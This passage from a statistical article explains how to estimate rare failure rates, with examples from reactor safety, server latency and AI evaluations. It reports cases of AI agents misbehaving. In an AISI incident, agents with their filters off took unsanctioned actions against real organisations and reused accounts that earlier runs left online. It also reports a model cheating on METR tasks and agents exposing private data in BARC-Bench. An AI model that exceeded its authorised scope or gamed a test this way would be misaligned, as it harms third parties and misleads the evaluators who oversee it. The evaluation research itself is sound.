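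Estimating a failure probability takes many more runs than showing that it is small. The standard error of an observed rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so as a fraction of $p$ it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

For a 10% error at $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this gives 999,900 runs, which would contain about 100 failures. When failures are rare, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so 40,000 runs, with about four failures, would leave an error of 50%. The analyst can reduce the number of runs needed only by deliberately making failures more common and correcting for it, or by extrapolating from less extreme results.

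### The service's 99th percentile from 1,000 runs

Ranks also give an interval around a percentile. In 1,000 runs of the service's model, the number of losses below the true 99th percentile averages 990, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times0.99\times0.01}$, or 3.1. The range within two standard deviations of that average is about 984 to 996, so the true percentile lies between the 984th and 996th losses in ascending order about 95% of the time (94.5% by the exact formula).

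For the service, those ranks correspond to losses of roughly 2,500 and 5,300. The true value is 3,277, so the interval extends much further above it than below. Losses in a heavy tail become more widely spaced as they grow, so a few ranks make a large difference at the upper end. With 10,000 runs, the interval would narrow to about 2,960 to 3,700.

A thousand runs are too few to put an upper limit on the 99.9th percentile. There is a 37% chance that all of them fall below it, and then even the largest loss in the batch underestimates the percentile. An analyst who reports 10,306 from a batch this size is relying on the fitted curve.

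### Objections to the 95/95 method

A tolerance limit comes from random runs, so a second batch gives a different limit. In *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, Pál and Makai (2005) regard this as a serious weakness. They drew 58 values (rounding down from 58.4, though engineers use 59) from a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value was about 45. They then drew 1,000 more batches, and in 224 of them the largest value was higher than in the first batch. The largest values ranged from 22.6 to 132.

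Their first batch had a fairly high maximum by chance. On average, half of all repeats have a higher maximum than the first batch, because two batches drawn in the same way are equally likely to contain the larger value. This holds for any continuous distribution and any number of runs. In their later paper, Pál and Makai point out that a regulator who repeats a plant owner's analysis will therefore find a smaller safety margin half the time. For this reason, they think the maximum of a batch should not be used to decide whether a plant is safe.

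The 95/95 statement, however, means that about 95% of batches will have a maximum above the true 95th percentile, and in the experiment 949 of the 1,000 did. Two maxima can differ widely and both exceed that percentile. In their 2002 paper, Pál and Makai had themselves described the many higher repeats as "in full agreement" with the method. A regulator who repeats the batch also gains information, because the largest of all 118 results is a tolerance limit for 97.5% of outcomes instead of 95%.

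Their objection is more persuasive as a warning about how people might use the method. A plant whose true 95th percentile is just above the safety limit has about a 5% chance of passing with each batch of runs. An owner who runs ten batches and submits the best one has a 40% chance of passing. Regulators can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and asking for every result, and they can reduce the scatter by requiring the second- or third-largest value.

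As an alternative, Pál and Makai propose the *sign test*. The engineer counts the runs that stay within the safety limit and calculates a Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the probability that a run complies. For a 95/95 conclusion from 100 runs, at least 99 must comply. With a single output, this leads to the same decisions as Wilks' method, since at most one run exceeds the limit exactly when the second-largest result is within it. The sign test is therefore no more repeatable. A plant that complies in 98% of possible runs would pass a 100-run test about 40% of the time, so two batches would disagree almost half the time. Pál and Makai acknowledge another drawback. The number of complying runs must be a whole number, so the actual confidence changes in jumps and is often well above 95%.

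The sign test is more useful when a system has to meet several limits at once, such as those on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen in the emergency cooling rule. The engineer counts a run as a success only if it meets all of them. In one of Pál and Makai's examples, two outputs each broke their limit in two runs out of 100, and in different runs. Separate tests show, at 95% confidence, that each output complies with probability at least 93.8%, but they don't give the lower figure of 91.1% for both outputs together.

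Pál and Makai (2013) also tried the 95/95 method on an invented device with 2,500 possible states, 25 of which broke a safety limit. Of 100 batches of 59 runs, 55 included none of the 25 unsafe states, as Wilks' formula predicts. A 95/95 conclusion was still correct, since 99% of the states were safe. Someone worried about the other 1% needs a stricter standard. With 458 runs per batch, which is almost exactly enough for 99/99, only one batch in 100 missed all the unsafe states, but just 27 included the worst one.

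### Runs that resemble each other

Wilks' formula multiplies the probabilities of separate runs, which is only valid if one run's result has no bearing on another's. Tests of AI models often break this condition, because testers put the same question in several languages, ask several questions about one text, or collect many answers to one prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic, adapts a correction from the social sciences. The analyst puts related questions into clusters and calculates

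$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s),$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the average score. The added term is large when questions in the same cluster tend to be above or below average together. If they are unrelated, it is close to zero.

Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. Dividing the number of questions in a test by the square of the ratio between these errors gives the number of independent questions that would have been equally informative.

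| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The smallest loss is in RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per text. Survey statisticians estimate this loss with Kish's *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites it as $1+\rho(\bar n-1)$, where $\bar n$ is the average cluster size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. MGSM has ten versions of each question, and Miller's ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28, so 2,500 questions give about as much information as 710 independent ones.

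The loss can be worse for rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one answer in 1,000 on average, and a tester collects 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts. If every prompt has the same chance of failure, the tester will see about 100 failures. If one prompt in 1,000 fails every time and the rest never do, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no failures in all 100,000 answers. To find one, the tester would need to try new prompts rather than collect more answers to the same ones.

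Miller makes the same point about average scores. The variance of a score comes partly from the choice of questions and partly from the randomness of the answers, and repeated answers reduce only the second part. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting two answers to each instead of one cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

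Miller's correction does not work when nothing fails, because every term in it is then zero. It is safer to count each prompt as one run. If ten answers to each of 300 prompts are all clean, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% for 3,000 independent answers, but 1% for 300 prompts. The 1% limit applies to the chance that a new prompt from the same population produces at least one failure in ten answers, so it also covers the average failure rate per answer.

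The correction is also unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and notes that, with 11 to 20, tests meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. In simulations with 2 to 60 clusters, Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were still too narrow when data were scarce. They suggest a Bayesian model that estimates how much difficulty varies between clusters.

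Testers have begun to use Miller's approach. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) break EU law. Its 600 requests are variations on 60 originals, with ten trials each, and it calculates the errors from the 60 originals. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them into one cluster, which reduces 195 results to 75 clusters in one measurement. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the correction to comparisons of many models, assuming that all pairs of questions within a cluster are equally correlated. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for these calculations, which all use long-established methods.

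Deciding what belongs in a cluster still takes judgement. Two prompts with no words in common may rely on the same weakness in a model, and a tester who does not know about the weakness will count them as independent.

### Wrong inputs

A tolerance limit describes the results a model would give if the analyst ran it forever. It does not show whether the real system behaves like the model. Pál and Makai note that engineers usually choose the input distributions in reactor calculations by judgement, and the 95% confidence does not cover mistakes in that judgement.

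For the computer service, assuming a log standard deviation of 1.2 when it is really 1.8 cuts the 99th percentile to about a quarter of its true value. A million runs would only make the wrong figure look precise, with a narrow interval from about 1,617 to 1,645. Losses at least that large would actually occur about one month in 17.

If the standard deviation of 1.5 was estimated from 36 independent months of accounts, its 95% interval is about 1.2 to 2.0. Even if the median is known exactly, the 99th percentile could then be anywhere from about 1,700 to 9,500. The interval from 1,000 runs was narrower, at 2,500 to 5,300. The limited accounts therefore already cause more uncertainty than the limited number of runs, and with 10,000 runs they would cause nearly all of it. Further runs would be more useful with different values of the standard deviation.

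Real measurements do not help either if the analyst fits the wrong curve to them. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, simulated samples from a lognormal distribution and estimated the chance of exceeding a threshold. The true chance was 5%. When they assumed a bell curve, their estimate was too low in 68% of samples of ten measurements and 71% of samples of 30.

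Wilks' method avoids that error because it assumes no curve, but it still needs a representative sample. To avoid months of extra work, Pérot and colleagues included 15 drums that had already been measured and chose only 23 of their 38 for new measurements. They compared the sample with the full population on plutonium content, production date, origin and radiation spectrum, and would have drawn again if it had not matched. These checks make a badly skewed sample less likely, but the formula's 90% confidence strictly applies only to independent random draws. The resulting limit was 8.3 litres of hydrogen a year per drum, below the target of 10. The results also agreed well with hydrogen measurements from the building's ventilation system, which do not depend on how the drums were chosen.

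## What is sampled when the system under test is a computer system or an AI model?

The engineers at Cadarache knew what they were sampling, because each measurement belonged to one drum. Someone testing a computer system has to choose the unit, such as one call to a server or the whole page a user is waiting for. A failure that is rare per call can be common per page, because loading one page may take many calls.

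### Slow servers and slow requests

Engineers who run large online services have long used percentiles to describe response times. Dean and Barroso (2013), in *The Tail at Scale*, give the example of a server that usually answers in 10 milliseconds but has a 99th percentile of one second. If a user's request needs only that server, one request in 100 is slow. A search engine, however, spreads each request over many servers that hold different parts of the data, and has to wait for the last of them. With 100 servers, the chance that at least one is slow is

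$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Most users would then wait a second or more, although each server is fast 99% of the time. Even if only one call in 10,000 is slow, a request that needs 2,000 servers will be slow almost one time in five. For 99% of the 100-server requests to be fast, each server can be slow in only about one call in 10,000, so an engineer with that target needs to know the 99.99th percentile of each server's response time.

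Dean and Barroso report the same effect in a Google service. The 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for a single call and 140 milliseconds for all the calls in a request. It was 70 milliseconds for the first 95% of calls to finish, so waiting for the slowest 5% accounted for half of the 140 milliseconds. One remedy is to send a copy of a late call to another server with the same data and use whichever answer arrives first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a copy after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with only 2% more calls.

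The 63% figure and the remedy both depend on servers being slow at different times. If a shared fault slowed all 100 servers together for 1% of the time, only 1% of requests would be slow, but the copies would be slow too.

Testers of AI agents must similarly choose whether to count failures per action or per attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents that took about 31 actions, such as searching a file or running a program, in each attempt. If each action had an independent 1% chance of a mistake the agent could not undo, 27% of attempts would contain at least one.

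### Answers, prompts, attempts and training runs

A language model generates each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Results also differ between prompts and between versions of a model. A tester can let any of these vary while holding the others fixed, and what the test measures depends on which ones vary.

| What varies | Question it answers |
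|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one prompt | How often will this particular request go wrong? |
| Different prompts | How much of the expected use is risky, and how risky are the worst prompts? |
| Whole agent attempts at one task | How often does the agent finish, fail or do harm once it can act on its own earlier steps? |
| Training runs | How much could the failure rate change if the developer trained the model again? |

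Testers sometimes try to remove the randomness by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how freely it picks less likely words, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied because of rounding errors and differences in how the computers group requests. In one case, two attempts at the same task began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one attempt searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Small differences can grow over a long attempt, so a failure rate for single answers is a poor substitute for one measured on whole attempts.

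Results vary between prompts partly because users differ. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent on simulated customers with different personalities. On the same task, the agent's success rate was 100% with some personalities and 50% with others. The experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks, so the difference could easily be chance. But a tester who simulates only polite customers cannot find such a difference.

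Evidence on training runs is scarcer because training a large model is expensive. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came closest to this comparison when it tested two checkpoints, or saved stages of training, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Given nine completions in 20 attempts, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint also completed a harder simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before.

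Two checkpoints are too few to estimate a percentile across training runs, and both come from the same training process. In practice, a tester can only measure the version at hand and test again when the developer changes it.

The tester's setup can affect the results more than chance does. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model's instructions to tools and returns the results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. A failure rate measured with one scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model would fail in a different product.

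### Why a yes/no failure has no useful percentile

Response times are numbers, so an engineer can sort them and find the 99th percentile, but many AI tests record only whether an answer or attempt failed. Suppose a model reveals private data in 0.5% of its answers, and the tester scores those answers 1 and all others 0. Every percentile up to the 99.5th, including the 99th, is then 0, and every one above it is 1. A percentile therefore shows only whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold, which is 1% for the 99th percentile. In the same way, the loan with a 4% chance of default had a 95% value at risk of zero.

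Expected shortfall doesn't help much either. The average score in the worst 1% of answers is 0.5, but this is the 0.5% failure rate divided by 1%. If the tester cares only about whether a failure happens, the rate and its confidence interval are enough.

Percentiles become useful again with a severity scale, such as the number of people whose data each answer reveals. If 0.5% of answers reveal anyone's data, the 99.9th percentile might be one person's address or a file on 10,000 customers, and the company would respond very differently to each. The tester has to write the scale before seeing the results and needs enough failures to fill in its upper end.

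The other option is to estimate a failure probability for each prompt and take percentiles across prompts. Suppose two models both fail on 0.5% of answers. The first has a 0.5% chance of failing on every prompt. The second never fails on 99% of prompts and fails half the time on the other 1%. The 99.5th percentile of the per-prompt failure probability is 0.5% for the first model and 50% for the second. A developer could repair the second model by finding the bad prompts, but the first has no prompts that are worse than the rest.

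This approach requires many answers to each prompt. If every prompt fails 20% of the time and the tester collects five answers to each, about a third of the prompts will show no failures and about 6% will show three or more. Some prompts would then look safe and others dangerous, although all are equally risky. Repeating prompts is not enough to estimate much smaller per-prompt failure probabilities, which need other methods.

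### One success in *k* attempts, or *k* out of *k*

Many tests of agents combine repeated attempts in one of two ways. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, these are $1-(1-p)^k$ and $p^k$. A tester who has made $m$ attempts at a task, with $c$ successes, estimates them as

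$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

and averages each over the tasks. The fractions count groups of attempts. With three successes in ten attempts, there are 45 possible pairs. At least one attempt succeeds in 24 of them and both succeed in three, so pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%.

For a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a network, the cautious measure is pass@k, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. For safe conduct, where a "success" is an attempt without harm, the cautious measure is pass^k, because one minus pass^k is the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts does harm. Both choices follow the same reasoning as the slow servers.

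Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each of the six combinations attempted every problem ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, making 60,000 attempts. For each combination and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that detecting a true improvement of two points would typically take about nine runs of the full test for each agent. If a developer runs each agent only once and reports a two-point gain, the gain may be due to chance.

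The gaps between pass@5 and pass^5 were much larger. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 34.4% of problems on a typical attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, a gap of 37.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points in their introduction as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. In their results, however, that figure is the largest gain from one attempt to the best of five, for Devstral-2 at temperature zero. It leaves out the drop from one attempt to succeeding on all five.

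These figures also help to separate variation between problems from variation between attempts. If every problem had given DeepSWE-preview the same 34.4% chance, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If it had always solved some problems and never solved the rest, both would have been 34.4%. The actual results are between these extremes. Many problems were consistently easy or hard for the model, but on others the outcome depended on the attempt.

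As with Miller's repeated answers, more rounds cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems. DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. As an estimate of performance on similar problems in general, its score has a standard error of about 2.1 points after one round, which would fall only to about 1.6 after ten.

### Safe five times out of five

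In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) apply pass^k to safe conduct. They gave agents 110 ordinary requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one task, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee's poor results, and the agent has to book it without putting the reason in a calendar the whole company can read. Each agent attempted every task five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided harm in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks. The figure was 37.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 23.6% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one safe attempt in five were enough, Gemini would score 46.4% and DeepSeek 51.8%, which would reverse their order.

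Gemini was unsafe in all five attempts on 54% of tasks, and safe in some attempts but unsafe in others on 23%. For DeepSeek, the figures were 48% and 43%. A tester who tried each task once would therefore get a fairly accurate view of which tasks Gemini handles badly, but could easily miss many of DeepSeek's failures.

Search engineers can deal with a slow server by sending a second request, but a second attempt doesn't help an office whose agent has published the reason for a meeting. This is a good reason to report pass^k for safe conduct. But pass^k falls as $k$ rises, so a score for five attempts can't be compared with one for ten. It also magnifies scoring errors. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of safe attempts as unsafe, an agent that was always safe would fail about 10% of tasks at $k = 5$.

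Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, as the judge. It agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the 300 attempts they checked. Li and colleagues also counted an attempt as safe if the agent stopped and asked the user for a decision, so an agent that only asked questions would score 100%.

These percentages don't measure the chance of harm in everyday office work, because Li and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult. For the first 63, they kept tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely about two times in three. They then used AI models to produce 47 variants of these tasks, which they held to a similar standard of difficulty. The variants may test the same weakness more than once, so the 110 tasks probably provide less information than 110 unrelated ones would. The tasks are useful for comparing agents on hard cases, but an employer would need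 a sample of its own requests to estimate how often an agent would cause harm.

### Three completed attacks in ten attempts

Ten attempts can establish little about a rate, as AISI's first test of Mythos Preview shows. The test used a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

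The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for three successes in ten runs extends from about 7% to 65%. At the observed rate of 30%, an attacker making five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. That chance would be 29% at the low end of the interval and more than 99% at the high end. The test shows that the model can complete the attack, but how reliably it does so remains very uncertain.

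The number of completed steps is a rough measure of severity. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and three of its ten attempts reached 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Reporting only the average would give the impression that an attack typically stops two-thirds of the way through. The highest tenth of attempts matters more to a defender, and in this sample it was a complete takeover of the network. The measure is limited because the steps are not equally harmful and no attempt can score more than 32.

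AISI's charts also show the range from the lowest to the highest number of steps. This range is not a confidence interval. By Wilks' formula, one can be only 65% confident that the highest of ten attempts is above the 90th percentile, and only 41% confident for the highest of five. The range also tends to widen with more attempts, and AISI made between five and 15 depending on the model and the budget. A model may therefore seem more variable just because AISI tested it more often.

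The 30% rate applies to a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The rate could be lower on a real network, because the simulated one had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In a real network, a failed first attempt might also alert the defenders and make the next one harder, so the figure calculated for five independent attempts would be too high.

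### Ten runs in 122

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The agents were supposed to solve a cyber range, and AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models on two ranges. AISI found no resulting harm, and a human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt.

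Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The runs were not independent draws from one population, because the models behaved very differently, but if they had been, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. All but two of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
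| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The combined rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as many times and each model's rate had stayed the same, the combined rate would have been about 12%. An organisation that uses only one of these models would learn more from that model's row than from the combined rate.

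Even the intervals for single models are probably too narrow. One agent left accounts and other materials online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The nine affected Mythos 5 runs may therefore contain much less information than nine independent runs. Counting all 19 actions as separate failures would make the intervals narrower still.

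The inputs were also unusual. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so solving the task within the intended limits wrongly appeared impossible to the agent. But agents in other runs broke the limits even when they had the information they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. The test is good evidence that these models can act this way, but the 21% figure applies to Mythos 5 in this setup, with its filters off and earlier agents' materials within reach.

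### What a 50% or 80% time horizon describes

A model's success rate on a task depends on how difficult the task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, proposed a measure that accounts for this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

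METR tries each model on over a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it makes about eight attempts at each one, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $t$ the length of a task, the curve has the form

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^b,$$

where $b$ sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours and $b=1$. Its 80% horizon is one hour, because odds of four to one require a task a quarter as long. Its 99% horizon is only about two and a half minutes.

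These percentages are success rates, not percentiles. An 80% horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. It does not mean that 80% of the model's attempts take less than an hour, or that the model works for an hour.

The 80% or 99% horizon is more useful than the 50% one for work that has to be dependable. When the concern is a dangerous capability, tasks longer than the 50% horizon can matter, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. With ten attempts, an attacker needs only a 6.7% chance on each to have a 50% chance overall. For the invented model, that corresponds to a task of about 56 hours, 14 times its 50% horizon. However, the 6.7% is an average over tasks of that length, and if the model could always do one such task in 15 and never the others, nine extra attempts would achieve nothing. The curve would be the same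 if the model had a 6.7% chance on every task, so the tester also needs the results of repeated attempts at each task.

AISI calculates horizons for cyber tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks are similar to those in AISI's collection and the model is given 2.5 million tokens for each. To show the uncertainty, AISI resamples the tasks and the attempts 1,000 times and recalculates the horizon each time. This captures variation between tasks and between attempts, but not between training runs or scaffolds.

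The method becomes less useful when a model stops failing. AISI has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If those tasks were a random sample of long cyber tasks, this result would still be compatible with a model that cannot reliably complete up to 39% of such tasks. Further attempts at the same six would not reduce that figure. AISI therefore says the newest models are at the limit of what its collection can measure.

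The definition of a failure can affect the result more than the sample does. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on some tasks. Counting those attempts as failures gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Reporting only the first estimate and its interval would hide the fact that the other scoring rules give results far outside that interval.

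## How can failures too rare for plain sampling be measured?

A tester will rarely see a failure that happens once in a billion runs, and measuring its rate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion runs. Two methods older than language models can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. *Importance sampling* samples from an altered system in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. *Multilevel splitting* concentrates on the runs that come closest to failing.

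### Importance sampling

Suppose a system produces outcome $x$ with probability $p(x)$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the outcome is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of the same outcome in an altered system. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability $P$ unchanged:

$$P=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over runs of the altered system, in which each failure counts as its *weight*, $p(x)/q(x)$, instead of 1. To estimate it, the tester adds up the failures' weights and divides by the number of runs. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered system can produce every failure that the original can.

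For example, suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the altered system fails half the time. If the alteration makes every failure 5,000 times more likely, each one has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 runs will fail, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. Only the number of failures varies from batch to batch, so the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.5}{500\times0.5}}\approx4.5\%.$$

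Plain sampling would need about five million runs to do as well. An ideal altered system would produce only failures, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the original. Every run would then have a weight of exactly 0.0001, so one run would be enough, but the tester would already have to know the failure rate to build such a system.

The method works much less well if the alteration increases some kinds of failure more than others. Suppose half of the original system's failures are leaked passwords and half are deleted files. The altered system leaks a password in half of its runs but deletes a file in only one run in 10,000. A leak then has a weight of 0.0001 and a deletion has a weight of 0.5. The estimate is still correct when averaged over many batches, but about 95% of 500-run batches contain no deletion and give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true rate. Because all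 the observed weights in these batches are equal, the tester also calculates an error of only 4.5%. In nearly all the remaining batches, a single deletion raises the estimate to about 0.00105, more than ten times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Testers often check whether the observed weights are roughly equal, but Yang and colleagues point out that this check cannot reveal kinds of failure that never appeared in the sample.

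Language models make it harder to keep the weights even. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its weight is a product too. If the original model were 10% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 100 tokens, the answer's weight would be $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The tester also needs both models' probabilities for each token, and usually needs access to the model's internal parameters to alter it.

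### Multilevel splitting

Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure. For a simulated car, this might be the smallest gap to any other vehicle. The tester sets a series of levels $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$, of which the last is the failure itself, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

$$P=P(L_1)\times P(L_2\mid L_1)\times\dots\times P(L_K\mid L_{K-1}).$$

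The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps those that reach the first level, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The copies continue with fresh random events, and the tester repeats the process at the next level.

If a failure requires passing through four stages, each with probability 0.1, its overall probability is 1 in 10,000. Estimating one stage from 1,000 runs gives a relative error of $\sqrt{0.9/100}$, or 9.5%. If the stages are independent, their squared errors add up, so the total relative error is $\sqrt{4\times0.009}$, or about 19%. With plain sampling, the same 4,000 runs would produce 0.4 failures on average, and reaching a 19% error would take about 278,000 runs.

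In practice, copies of one run share its history, so the stages are not fully independent and the error is larger. Splitting also requires some warning before a failure. If a run looks ordinary until it fails, the tester can't use the score to choose which runs to copy.

Engineers had used both methods on other AI systems before language models. In 2018 Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a self-driving system would crash in simulated highway traffic. A year later, Stefan Webb and colleagues used splitting to estimate how often random changes to an image would make a classifier mislabel it.

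### Rare tokens from very small models

The work on language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. They asked only how often a model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next when given a random string of tokens. Only the input varies, because the model always picks its top-ranked token.

Wu and Hilton used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. They could therefore run about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions and use the results as reference values. Of the methods they tested, importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the chosen token, did best. Another method works on *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally before choosing a token. It splits each set of activations into two parts and recombines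 parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial cases.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-evaluated the methods on these models and ranked them differently. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester facing a real failure would not have those answers. They also fixed a bug in the recombination method, which improved its results.

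Their own method applies splitting to the activations. The score is how far the chosen token is below the model's top choice. At each stage, the program keeps the best 40% of 2,000 sets of activations, copies them, and varies the copies without letting their scores fall below that stage's cutoff. At 40% per stage, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

On 256 tokens with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, recombination tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more and included some severe underestimates. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. One measure that Wu and Hilton used scores an estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ as

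$$\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1.$$

On this scale, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For estimates 1,000 times too low or too high, the penalties are 992 and 5.9. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so Parulekar and Liu devised a version that stays finite and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

| Average loss (lower is better) | Splitting | Recombination |
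|---|---:|---:|
| Errors in both directions cost about the same, 1 layer | 17 | 67 |
| The same, 2 layers | 51 | 54 |
| The same, 4 layers | 28 | 47 |
| Underestimates cost much more, 1 layer | 670 | 8 |
| The same, 2 layers | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| The same, 4 layers | 4,547 | 857 |

A tester deciding whether to release a dangerous system may well prefer a method that errs on the high side, but can't depend on recombination to do so. Its upward bias comes from a false assumption of independence. For one of the eight input distributions, recombination's loss on the two-layer model was about 14,600, which only severe underestimates could have caused.

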